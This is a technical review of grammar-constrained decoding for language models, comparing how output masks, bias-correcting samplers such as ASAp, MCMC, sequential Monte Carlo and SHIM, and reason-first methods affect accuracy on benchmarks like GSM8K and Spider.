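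The size of the gains needs some unpacking, because the mask enforced two kinds of rule. A format rule only required a record with the right fields. A validity rule also restricted the answer, for example to exactly four letters on Last Letter. The paper's headline gain of 17.4 points comes from Llama3-8B on that task, with free reasoning before the JSON:

| Mask on Llama3-8B's answer | Correct |
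|---|---|
| None | 53.6% |
| Format rule | 53.6% |
| Format rule and four letters | 71.0% |

All of the gain came from requiring an answer of the right length. In one reply, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya" as its answer. The four-letter rule kept it from stopping there, so it wrote "oyaa". The improvement is real and added almost no overhead, but it depends on knowing the answer's length in advance. When the models reasoned freely first, the format rule alone gained at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models.

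When the models reasoned inside JSON, some gains from the mask were far larger. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7%. Without the mask, only 0.2% of its replies parsed, and the rest counted as wrong. Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42.1% to 71.8%, while its share of parseable replies rose from 58.7% to 99.9%. Dividing accuracy by the parseable share gives the proportion of parseable replies that were correct, which was about 72% for Llama3-8B and 91% for Qwen3-8B, with or without the mask. The mask made more replies parseable but left the quality of the reasoning about the same. Developers therefore get the full benefit if their program accepts only bare JSON, and much less if it can already strip a Markdown fence.

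Accuracy still differed between formats when the mask was on for all of them. With the four-letter rule, Llama3-8B scored 71.0% on Last Letter when it reasoned in free text first and 2.0% when it reasoned inside JSON. Kurt showed a Llama 3 model of the same size a worked example and got 77%, also with a four-letter rule and reasoning inside JSON. The model versions may differ, but most of the 75-point gap between the two JSON scores must come from the prompts.

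A smaller experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows that a mask can lower accuracy even when the prompt stays the same. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A mask that forbade them, and allowed substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing", lowered it by 6 to 9 points. The proof does not cover the second mask, because its grammar excludes the answer that the prompt asks for. In practice, the prompt and the mask should describe the same output.

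### Errors that a mask can repair

So far the tasks have been puzzles and exams, where the format is incidental. When the task is to fill in a record, the format is part of what the user wants, and masks tend to look better. Chavan scored the contents of the records separately from their structure in his test of five small models on 14 tasks. With XGrammar, the average score for content rose as follows:

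| Model | No mask | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |

The 1-billion-parameter model with the mask outperformed the 3-billion-parameter model without it. The mask improved results by fixing structural errors, and the remaining errors were in meaning.

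Even the content scoring is lenient. On the task that required a web search and an email, the masked Llama-3.2-1B got full marks for an email whose entire text was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." because the scoring checked only that the email had a body. With only 14 tasks, one such case can move a model's average by several points.

Very small models make the most structural errors, so they have the most to gain from a mask. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* reports that masks made from schemas raised success on JSON tasks by up to 27 points for Gemma 3 270M and up to 10 points for Llama 3.2 1B.

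In one test of function calling, the mask helped only the model that had been writing invalid calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes the test, which used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The mask raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and its share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote only valid calls, about 55% of which were correct, and the mask changed nothing. When no available function suited the request, Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases and Mistral-7B in 46%.

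A mask can also make extraction slightly worse. *STAGE* (2026) trained a model to turn text into JSON and then added a grammar. The share of correct values fell by two points, and the share of records that fitted the schema fell by four. The second drop is odd because the grammar is meant to enforce the schema. With greedy decoding, a mask that allows every valid token would leave an already valid record unchanged, so the most likely causes are a faulty mask or unfinished records.

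### A 25-point loss that the other studies do not explain

One experiment contradicts the view that the request does most of the damage. *Inference for Reasoning Models* measured all three conditions on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs per condition and hidden reasoning switched off:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
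| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting the format raised accuracy for two of the models and lowered it by 3.4 points for the third. The mask lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen, 4.4 for gpt-oss (a noisier figure) and 25.3 for Llama. In a failed first attempt, Qwen solved only 27% of the problems in free text, down from its usual 92% or so, because hidden reasoning was on and used up the token limit before the model reached an answer. Hidden reasoning can improve a model, but it can also ruin a comparison if the experiment doesn't allow enough tokens for it.

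Llama's 25-point drop in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the average drop of 1.6 points in "The Format Tax", or with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that masks did no harm when they enforced only the format the prompt asked for. Possible causes include a faulty mask, unfinished records, and a schema that puts the answer first.

A fourth possibility is that models in the "JSON requested" condition do not always follow the request, since no mask forces them to. Nguyen and colleagues found that models asked for a JSON record often wrote out their reasoning first and put the record at the end. Lenient scoring counts such a reply as correct, although the model reached its answer by ignoring the format. The mask then prevents this reasoning, and the whole loss in accuracy is attributed to the mask. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, 44% of the unmasked replies were malformed in some way, so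 the same problem may affect their results. The two terms in the equation at the start of the section therefore do not correspond neatly to two causes.

This would reconcile several of the results. The studies that compared different amounts of room for reasoning all found that models do worse on multi-step problems when they can't reason before they answer. The cause is sometimes the prompt, sometimes the field order and sometimes the mask. The studies also found that masks correct the structure of an output but seldom its meaning.

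The remaining dispute is over how much accuracy is lost. Nobody has shown how often a correct mask lowers a current model's accuracy by more than a point or two, or whether the strongest models still lose accuracy on problems near the limit of their ability. A better test would keep the prompt fixed, score every reply both strictly and leniently, and record how much each model wrote before the answer. It would also need larger open models, because commercial services do not let researchers inspect the mask.

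## Can better sampling remove the bias?

A decoder that sampled from the grammar-conditioned distribution would have no sampling bias, and several methods approach that distribution. They differ mainly in how much extra computation each output takes and how much of that computation the software can do in advance. Sampling closer to that distribution does not guarantee that the output is correct for the task.

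### Writing freely and discarding failures

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which generates whole outputs without a mask until the grammar allows one. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, where Z is the probability that an unmasked output is allowed, so it is slow when Z is small.

Z tends to shrink as outputs get longer. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, consider a model that makes an error with the same probability at every token. If that probability is 1%, an output of 100 tokens has a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37, probability of containing no errors, so getting an error-free output takes about 3 attempts on average. An output of 500 tokens takes about 150, and one of 1,000 tokens about 23,000.

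Unfamiliar formats are also a problem. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test scripts for the database program SQLite. The grammar had several mandatory lines, and only 2 of 500 unmasked outputs fitted it.

Plain rejection sampling can also repeat the same mistake on every attempt. Adaptive rejection sampling deletes each failed output from the model's distribution, so it can't come up again. It deletes only forbidden outputs, so the relative probabilities of the allowed ones don't change, and the accepted outputs are still exact samples from the model's distribution over allowed outputs.

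*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) removes many failures at once. If the grammar allows only one of 128,256 tokens at the start, a single check removes the other 128,255, which the simpler method would have to find one by one. This was 3.3 to 7 times better than the simpler method on molecules and small programs, where the grammar usually allowed 1 to 20 tokens per step. It helped little with SQL queries because few attempts failed in the first place. The method works poorly when there are many kinds of error, each rare and with a different beginning.

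### Learning from earlier outputs

Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm called ASAp along with their analysis of the bias. It keeps the mask, so every output is valid, and tries to reduce the bias from one output to the next. For each prefix w it stores an estimate of future validity, the probability that the unmasked model would continue w to an allowed output. The algorithm works as follows:

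1. Give every valid prefix an estimate of 1, which is the same as local masking.
2. Generate an output, multiplying each token's probability by the estimate for the prefix it leads to, then rescaling.
3. Go back through the output from end to start. Set the estimate for every forbidden continuation to 0, and replace the estimate for each prefix by

$$\hat\Phi(w) = \sum_v p(v \mid w)\,\hat\Phi(wv).$$

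4. Repeat from step 2 with the new estimates.

Suppose the model writes three random bits, the grammar requires exactly one 1, and the first output is `100`. After `10`, the grammar allows only a 0, which the model writes half the time, so the estimate for `10` falls to 1/2. After `1`, the grammar again allows only a 0, so the estimate for `1` falls to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The estimate for `0` is still 1, because no output has started with 0 yet. In the second round, the first bit is therefore 1 with a weight of 1/2 × 1/4 and 0 with a weight of 1/2 × 1, which rescale to probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5.

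Suppose the second output is `010`. The estimate for `01` falls to 1/2 while `00` stays at 1, so the estimate for `0` becomes 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, compared with a true value of 1/2. The table shows the probabilities for the next output after each round.

| Outputs so far | `100` | `010` | `001` | Total variation from conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.17 |
| `100` | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0.13 |
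| `100`, `010` | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.17 |
| `100`, `010`, `001` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

After two rounds, the distribution is as far from the target as it was at the start. The estimates begin too high and fall only along paths the algorithm has tried, so the algorithm favours untried paths. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates become exact as the number of outputs grows, but the distribution can first move further from the target.

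For real grammars, this can take a very long time. Park and colleagues generated 2,000 outputs with Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems, and on some problems the divergence from the target had barely shrunk by the end. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that, on the SQLite scripts, 100 outputs from ASAp were further from the target than outputs from local masking.

Melcer and colleagues point out that the rejection version of ASAp amounts to sampling without replacement, so it works well only if a few errors account for most of the failures. It also restarts from the beginning after each error. Their own method usually goes back only part of the way. It removes the failed text from the distribution, then uses the acceptance rule of speculative decoding to decide how much of the text's beginning to keep. It can usually keep most of the text because the removal barely changes the distribution.

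This makes the result approximate. In a test on three-letter strings made from three equally likely letters, Melcer and colleagues forbade every string starting with A except `AAC`. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target was 0.38 for local masking, 0.15 for their method and 0.001 for ASAp. When they forbade all but four of the 27 strings, ASAp needed 3.6 model runs per output token and their method needed 2.1.

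They also asked Mistral-7B to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A. Local masking produced misspellings such as "investiging" and "computionl", because the model had started words that it could not finish without an A. ASAp returned only "History of Intelligence", probably because it had reached the limit of 2,000 model runs. The approximate method wrote a fluent paragraph about "intelligent technology".

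### Revising a finished output

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a complete output and changes it repeatedly. In the version by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the software generates an output y with local masking, cuts it at a random point and generates a new ending with the mask. The result is a proposal y′. The software replaces y with y′ with probability

$$a = \min\left(1,\; \frac{p(y')\,r(y \mid y')}{p(y)\,r(y' \mid y)}\right),$$

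where r(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current output is y. Otherwise it keeps y. Every output along the way is valid, and the distribution moves steadily towards p(y | G) as the number of steps grows.

The formula is simplest if the software always discards the whole output and starts again. The proposal probability is then q(y′), the probability under local masking, and p(y′)/q(y′) is the product of the feasible masses along y′. In the five-bit example, this product is 1/16 for `00000` and 1 for every other allowed string. The software therefore always accepts a move away from `00000`, but accepts a move to it with probability 1/16. The probability of `00000` falls from 0.50 to 0.27 after one step, 0.16 after two and 0.10 after three, and it approaches the correct value of 1/17, or about 0.059.

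On the problems from Park and colleagues' study, ten steps reduced the divergence by a factor of about 5 compared with local masking when the software started every output from scratch, and by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 when it kept part of the previous output. It is surprising that starting from scratch worked best, because that version learns nothing from its earlier outputs except which one to keep. Its ten steps add ten complete generations to the first, so it generates eleven outputs to return one.

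### Weighting several partial outputs

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the bias during generation by comparing several partial outputs, called particles. Each particle starts with a weight of 1. At every step, the software adds one token to each particle using the mask and multiplies the particle's weight by the feasible mass. It then resamples, which means drawing a new set of particles from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and making all the weights equal again. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to large language models, using a similar amount of computation to beam search.

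Suppose there are four particles in the five-bit example, two of which start with 0 and two with 1. The next step could look like this:

| Particle | After adding a bit | Feasible mass | Chance per draw when resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0` | `00` | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| `0` | `00` | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| `1` | `10` | 1 | 1/3 |
| `1` | `11` | 1 | 1/3 |

The new set of four might be `00`, `10`, `11` and `11`. The expected share of particles that start with 0 has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. With a very large number of particles, the share would keep falling, to 1/5, 1/9 and then 1/17. With only four, there is a 1 in 16 chance that they all start with 0, and resampling can then never produce a string that starts with 1. With one particle, the method is the same as local masking.

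Beam search also keeps several partial outputs, but it ranks them by the probability of the text so far. It can rank one too low if that output has many good continuations that each have a small probability. The feasible mass, by contrast, adds up the probabilities of all these continuations.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it then puts almost all of its probability on completing "mortgage". Very little is left for continuations the rule allows, so resampling will probably drop this particle in favour of one that chose a shorter word earlier.

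Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, extended the method to checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary, such as executing a partial program on test data. The software runs these checks only on its current particles and gives any particle that fails a weight of zero. The method therefore conditions on the checks as well as the grammar. The checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

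Lipkin and colleagues removed the need to check the whole vocabulary even for the mask. Their software draws a token from the model, checks it, and if the token is forbidden, removes it and draws again. This gives the same distribution as masking but no longer reveals the feasible mass, which the weights need. The software therefore continues drawing until it finds another allowed token, and estimates the feasible mass as

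$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1-\psi}{n+1},$$

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first success, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds.

In the egg example, after `{"x": `, the model gives `12` a probability of 0.5, the quotation mark 0.3, and `1` and `null` 0.1 each. If the software draws the quotation mark, then `12`, then `1`, the estimate is (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35, while the true value is 0.6. Single estimates can be far off, but they average exactly 0.6 over all possible draws, so the weights are correct on average. The software typically checked only two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task where checking every token was slow, the software took 0.13 seconds per output instead of 6.9.

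### Masks that look ahead

The number of particles needed depends on how good the partial outputs are before resampling. Dang and colleagues improve them in two ways. The first is a mask that allows a token only if the output can still finish within the token budget. Suppose the egg record may have at most seven tokens, including the end token. After `{"x": 12`, three tokens are left, so the mask allows one more digit. After `{"x": 120`, only two are left, for the closing brace and the end token, so the mask forbids another digit.

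To build this mask, the software works backwards through the finite-state machine that describes the format. It marks the states in which the output is complete, then those that can reach completion in one token, in two, and so on. During generation, the mask allows only tokens that lead to a state marked for the number of tokens left. Generation with Llama-3.1-8B took 1.86 milliseconds per token with this mask, 1.83 with an ordinary mask and 1.69 with no mask. Every function call was valid, including the 5% of JSON calls that had failed under local masking.

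A mask of this kind ensures that an output can be finished, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to finish it. Dang and colleagues estimate that probability with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text generator. At each step, the generator is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. They trained it to imitate Llama using 2 million of Llama's outputs. Generating the outputs took about two hours on a graphics processor, and training took between 12 minutes and 3 hours.

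The hidden Markov model and the format both have a fixed number of states, so a program can add up the probabilities of all possible endings. If h is the hidden state, s the state of the format and r the number of tokens left, the probability of finishing correctly is

$$B_r(h,s) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid h) \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h)\, B_{r-1}(h', s_v),$$

where s<sub>v</sub> is the state of the format after token v. Forbidden tokens contribute nothing, and B<sub>0</sub> is 1 if the output is complete and 0 if it isn't. This is the same backward calculation as for the mask, with probabilities in place of yes or no.

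The decoder combines the resulting token probabilities with Llama's own. Because the simple model is only an imitation, sequential Monte Carlo then corrects the remaining errors. The extra calculation raised the time per token to between 5.3 and 17.3 milliseconds, depending on the number of hidden states. Each format also has to be written as a finite-state machine, so this method can't handle unlimited nesting. The machine for SQL had about 32,000 states and could follow several paths at once. A version that follows one path at a time didn't fit into memory.

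### Preparing the correction in advance

SHIM, the system by Özgü and colleagues, estimates future validity from information that the masking engine already has, without imitating the whole language model. For example, an output in their grammar for logical formulas may begin with `(bv`. At that point the parser has recorded only the opening bracket, but the lexer has narrowed the next word to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`, and the candidate token shows which one the model is about to write.

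To train SHIM for a grammar, the researchers let the language model write 1,000 outputs without a mask. For each token, they recorded the parser's state, the lexer's state and the token itself, along with whether the finished output was valid. They then fitted a small model to predict validity from the two states and the token, which took at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction and rescales.

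The following figures are averages of the published results for Mistral-7B over the 14 formula grammars. Divergence is measured as before, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

| Method | Divergence from conditioning | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 0.165 | 3.0 |
| ASAp, 100 outputs per grammar | 0.351 | 16.6 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.5 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.5 |
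| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.6 |

SHIM with logistic regression was even faster than local masking, probably because it less often chose tokens that forced the model into long endings. The comparison puts ASAp at a disadvantage, because Özgü and colleagues ran it for only 100 outputs, while Park and colleagues had run it for 2,000. Özgü and colleagues stopped at 100 because ASAp was so slow. On a full SQL grammar, it took about 84 minutes to produce a single output, compared with 3 to 4 seconds for SHIM, because ASAp tracked every possible way of parsing the text separately.

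The evidence for SQL covers only four queries. With logistic regression, SHIM came closer to the target than local masking on three of them. On the fourth, the only one with a join, the divergence from the target rose from 0.25 with local masking to 0.38 with SHIM. SHIM's inputs describe the position in the grammar but leave out most of what the model has written, and this omission may matter more when a query involves several tables. Training also requires enough valid examples, and with a format like the SQLite scripts, 1,000 unmasked outputs would contain about four.

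Nie and colleagues compared several ways to estimate future validity on balanced brackets, using a toy model for which they could calculate the right answer. One-step lookahead uses the feasible mass at the next step as its estimate. In the five-bit example, its estimate would be 1/2 for a first bit of 0 and 1 for a first bit of 1, so a third of the outputs would start with 0. That is better than half, but still far from the correct 1/17. Monte Carlo rollouts instead have the model finish the output several times from each candidate token and use the fraction of valid results as the estimate.

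| Estimate | Total variation from conditioning | Extra model runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| None (local masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One-step lookahead, reusing current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One-step lookahead, running the model again | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Four rollouts per candidate | 0.047 | 43.2 |
| Eight rollouts per candidate | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation | 0.014 | none during generation |

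The remaining 0.014 for the exact calculation is sampling noise. Rollouts nearly match the exact calculation, but they are far too slow for normal use. The low-compute form of lookahead can also make results worse. On three small JSON schemas, it raised the total variation by 0.02 to 0.05, because a single token can change what may follow so much that the current probabilities are a poor guide.

Nie and colleagues also prove how accurate an estimate has to be. If every estimate at a step is within δ of the true value, and the allowed tokens have an average future validity of Φ̄, the total variation at that step is at most

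$$\frac{\delta}{\bar\Phi - \delta}.$$

If the average is 0.5, estimates within 0.05 of the true values keep the total variation at that step to at most 0.11, but if the average is 0.001, even estimates within 0.0005 give no guarantee. For rare formats, the relative error is what matters. If every estimate is within 10% of its true value, the total variation is at most 0.11, however small the values are.

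The exact calculation is practical for records with few possible values. Nie and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-8B on small JSON records, and it removed the bias completely on all of them. The largest of these records allows 2,000 strings and required calculations for 4,232 partial outputs. Each new prompt needs a new calculation because the model's probabilities depend on the prompt.

### Does a closer match give better answers?

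Only some of these studies measured both closeness and results on tasks:

| Study | Closeness to the target | Results on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | yes | correct programs |
| Melcer and colleagues | on a toy model | readers' ratings |
| Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues | yes | coverage in software tests |
| Loula and colleagues | on one problem per task | accuracy |
| Lipkin and colleagues | not in the main comparison | accuracy or validity |
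| Dang and colleagues | no | accuracy |
| Özgü and colleagues | yes | no |
| Nie and colleagues | yes | no |

Park and colleagues' results were mixed. On one string-processing problem, ASAp quickly approached the target and produced 1,588 correct outputs out of 2,000, while local masking produced 12. On another, which asks for a program that turns names into initials, ASAp produced 69 correct outputs and local masking 363. ASAp converged slowly there, and local masking's bias happened to favour the most likely answer. ASAp produced correct outputs 38% more often than local masking on the bit-vector problems and 73% less often on the string problems that both methods could solve.

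Loula and colleagues measured the effects of weights, resampling and extra checks separately, using ten particles and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 for planning goals and SQL queries, and a drug-likeness score for molecules.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | SQL queries (Spider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.531 |
| Local masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.559 |
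| Weights on finished outputs | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.597 |
| Weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | 0.596 |
| Weights, resampling and extra checks | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.620 |

Weights alone improved results by about 4 points on SQL and on molecules. They did not help on planning goals, where the improvement came from resampling. For molecules, most of the improvement came from the extra check, a program that tests whether a partial molecule is chemically possible. Because this check is a better constraint, the gain from it is little evidence about the bias of local masking.

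Two other studies found gains on Spider with models of the same size. In Lipkin and colleagues' test, accuracy rose from 56.9% with a mask to 60.8% with five weighted particles, but the time per question rose from 1.1 to 5.3 seconds. Drawing ten unmasked outputs and discarding the invalid ones did almost as well in about half the time, with 60.0% accuracy in 2.8 seconds. In Dang and colleagues' test, going from one particle to eight with an ordinary mask raised accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%. With eight particles, the budget-aware mask reached 69.0% and the hidden Markov model 69.1%, a difference too small to matter on 500 questions. With a single particle, the hidden Markov model scored only 56.2%.

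Lipkin and colleagues' largest gain on a common format was on JSON schemas, where their score rose from 78.1% to 90.3%. This score measures only whether the record fits the schema, so the gain needs a different explanation. Their checker detected some violations only after the model had gone too far to avoid them, and resampling removed the affected particles. A complete mask would have prevented these violations without any weighting.

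Sampling from the right distribution matters most when the user wants many different outputs. Fuzzing, for example, finds bugs by running a program on many automatically varied inputs, and a varied set of starting inputs helps it reach more of the code. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated 100 starting inputs for SQLite with each method and ran the fuzzer for an hour. The fuzzer reached 28.3% of the program's branches with inputs from local masking, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with the best version of Markov chain Monte Carlo. That version, which cuts outputs mostly where the model is uncertain, was the furthest of the three tested from the target distribution, though the differences were small.

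## Does it help to reason first and format afterwards?

Sampling exactly from the grammar-conditioned distribution doesn't help a model that has no room to write out its working. A developer can provide this room by adding a reasoning field to the record, letting the model write free text before the record starts, or having it write a draft in a separate call.

### A reasoning field

Adding a field is the simplest remedy because only the schema changes. For the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, the record could be:

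```
{"steps": "81/3 = 27, 27 + 1 = 28, 28/2 = 14",
 "answer": 14}
```

The mask stays on, but it allows nearly every token inside a text field, so the model can do the arithmetic there and then copy the result. For this to work, the schema has to put `steps` before the answer, and the engine has to enforce that order. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that left-to-right models lose a good deal of accuracy when the prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning.

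Even the field's name can matter, because the model reads it before writing the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, kept the fields and their order fixed and changed the name `steps` to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". When the prompt still used `steps`, this change raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%. When the prompt used the long name too, Llama scored 68.5%, and six of the seven models did better than with the short name.

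### What a very short answer rules out

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that some problems need room for reasoning. Suppose the question is whether a driver can get from one point to another on a map of one-way streets, and the grammar allows only "yes" or "no". A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and earlier work showed that a circuit of fixed depth can do the same calculation, however long the input. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. If the grammar allows only finitely many answers, the longest one limits the number of steps, so the whole calculation stays within TC<sup>0</sup>.

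The street problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, which contains the problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. According to the theorem, if TC<sup>0</sup> and NL are different, as is widely believed, no model of fixed depth that may write only "yes" or "no" can answer the street question correctly for maps of every size.

A second theorem adds a reasoning part R in front of the original grammar G:

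$$G_a \to R\,G.$$

For any program, some language model can carry it out one step at a time inside R and then write the result in G. The model needs about as many tokens as the program has steps.

These theorems are about the length of the output, so a model that answered in one word without a mask would face the same limit. The first theorem doesn't apply to a schema with a free-text field, because such a schema allows infinitely many strings. The second guarantees that a suitable model exists, but not that training will produce one.

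### Switching the mask on and off

CRANE, the decoder that Banerjee and colleagues built on this idea, applies the mask only between the markers `<<` and `>>`. The prompt instructs the model, with examples, to put every formula between them. Once the model produces `<<`, the mask enforces the grammar for formulas until `>>`, and then the model writes freely again. The mask therefore also applies to formulas in the middle of the reasoning.

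They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with variables in place of numbers, where the answer is a formula. Averaging their results over nine models gives these accuracies:

| | Answer at once | Reason first |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 27.0% | 31.6% |
| Mask on the formulas | 28.3% | 36.7% |

When the models answered without reasoning first, the mask made little difference, so it can't have been what limited their performance. Reasoning added about 5 points without a mask and 8 with one. It also lengthened the outputs to an average of 131 to 269 tokens, compared with 17 to 36 for masked formulas alone.

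CRANE weakens the guarantee, because only the prompt makes the model write the markers. Depending on the model, 88% to 100% of its formulas were valid.

### Draft-conditioned constrained decoding

Reddy and colleagues separate reasoning and formatting completely:

1. The model reads the question and writes a draft in free text, without a mask.
2. The same model, or another one, reads the question and the draft and writes the record under the mask.

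If x is the question, d the draft and w the record so far, the feasible mass in the second pass is

$$\alpha(w, d) = \sum_{a \in A(w)} p(a \mid x, d, w).$$

The set of allowed tokens, A(w), doesn't depend on the draft, so the output has the same guarantee as before. But the draft changes the model's probabilities. Reddy and colleagues argue that having a worked solution in the context makes the model more likely to write the record even without the mask, so the mask removes less and distorts the answer less. In the equation example, where local masking favoured 27, the draft raised the probability of the correct answer, 14, to nearly 1.

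They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of problems. In one set, FOLIO, the model translates several sentences into logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. An output counted as correct only if it was also valid. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Test | What the grammar allows | Mask only | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | steps, then an answer | 64.5% | 77.8% |
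| MATH-500 | steps, then an answer | 29.0% | 41.9% |
| GSM-Symbolic | a formula | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| FOLIO | definitions, premises and a conclusion, with comments | 19.5% | 24.3% |

Small models gained the most. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 15.2% to 39.0% on GSM8K. Across all models and tests, Reddy and colleagues report averages of 32.9% with the mask alone and 43.5% with a draft, although their detailed results average 44.0% with a draft.

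The second model can be smaller than the first. A 7-billion-parameter model writing the drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing the records together scored about 91% on GSM8K, compared with 86% for a single 14-billion-parameter model under the mask.

### Is it the feasible mass or the reasoning?

The results show that drafts help, but the explanation is doubtful. All records share the same opening, so low feasible mass there doesn't make any answer more likely than another. A draft raises the feasible mass and also gives the model room to reason, and either could produce the gain. On GSM-Symbolic, the masked model had no room to reason, so that comparison can't separate the two effects. The tests on GSM8K and MATH-500 are more informative because the masked model already had a `steps` field before the answer.

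Reddy and colleagues blame the mask because of a MATH-500 test in which they changed the prompt and the mask separately. In the first two rows below, correct answers count in any format. The third row comes from their main results, where they used a similar prompt to request JSON, applied no mask, and counted only valid records.

| Condition, averaged over six models | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No format requested, any correct answer counts | 51.8% |
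| JSON requested, any correct answer counts | 48.7% |
| JSON requested, record must also be valid | 27.6% |
| JSON requested and masked | 29.0% |

The mask doesn't lower the score when masked and unmasked replies are scored equally strictly. The 20-point drop from the second row to the last appears only when unmasked replies are scored more leniently, so many of the correct unmasked answers must have been in replies that broke the format, perhaps because the model reasoned outside the record. Mathematical notation may also have broken the format in some replies, since models often write a square root as `\sqrt`, which isn't legal inside a JSON string unless the backslash is doubled.

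The effect of draft length is better evidence. If a draft helped mainly by making the format more likely, a short one should provide much of the benefit. With Llama-3.1-8B, a draft of at most 256 tokens raised accuracy on MATH-500 only from 28.6% to 29.2%, while a limit of 1,024 tokens raised it to 34.8%. The gain also shrank when both methods had the same total token limit, with half of it reserved for the draft. It fell from 23 points to 3.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 14 to 9 for Llama-3.2-1B. Some gain remained, so the extra tokens don't explain all of the draft's benefit.

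Feasible mass poorly predicts which models gain accuracy from a draft. On MATH-500, the draft raised feasible mass most for the two Llama models, from 0.46 to 0.82 and from 0.71 to 0.88, yet these two gained the least accuracy, 6 points each. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained almost 20 points, although its feasible mass rose only from 0.67 to 0.78. Reddy and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.71 between feasible mass and correctness across individual drafts, but a muddled draft could easily lower both. Choosing among five drafts by majority vote also worked better than choosing by feasible mass, with 50.0% against 47.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

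Raising the feasible mass can still help at steps where the allowed outputs differ. In the weather example, if a draft says the unit code is F, the model is likely to close the quotation marks right after `F` instead of continuing into `Fahrenheit`, which leaves little bias to correct. But most of the measured gain seems to come from reasoning outside the record.

### Switching once, on a trigger token

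*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect in a single call. Its method, In-Writing, lets the model generate text freely until it produces a trigger token, then applies the mask to everything that follows. The model generates the record with its reasoning still in context, so the reasoning serves as the draft.

The choice of trigger strongly affects accuracy. An opening brace starts a JSON record, but it can also appear in the middle of a calculation, where using it as a trigger makes the mask cut the reasoning short. Qwen3.5-9B solved 61.9% of GSM8K when the brace was one of two triggers and 93.4% when the end token was the only one. With the end token as the trigger, the software waits until the model tries to end its reply, then drops that token and starts the record. This adds only 5 to 20 tokens.

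These experiments are also evidence against the feasible-mass explanation. The prompts asked for a sentence containing "answer is:", not a JSON record, and the model would otherwise have stopped there, so the start of a record must have been very improbable. Yet on GSM8K, with no examples in the prompt, In-Writing beat a second call to a larger model by 0.4 to 3.2 points on all nine models tested.

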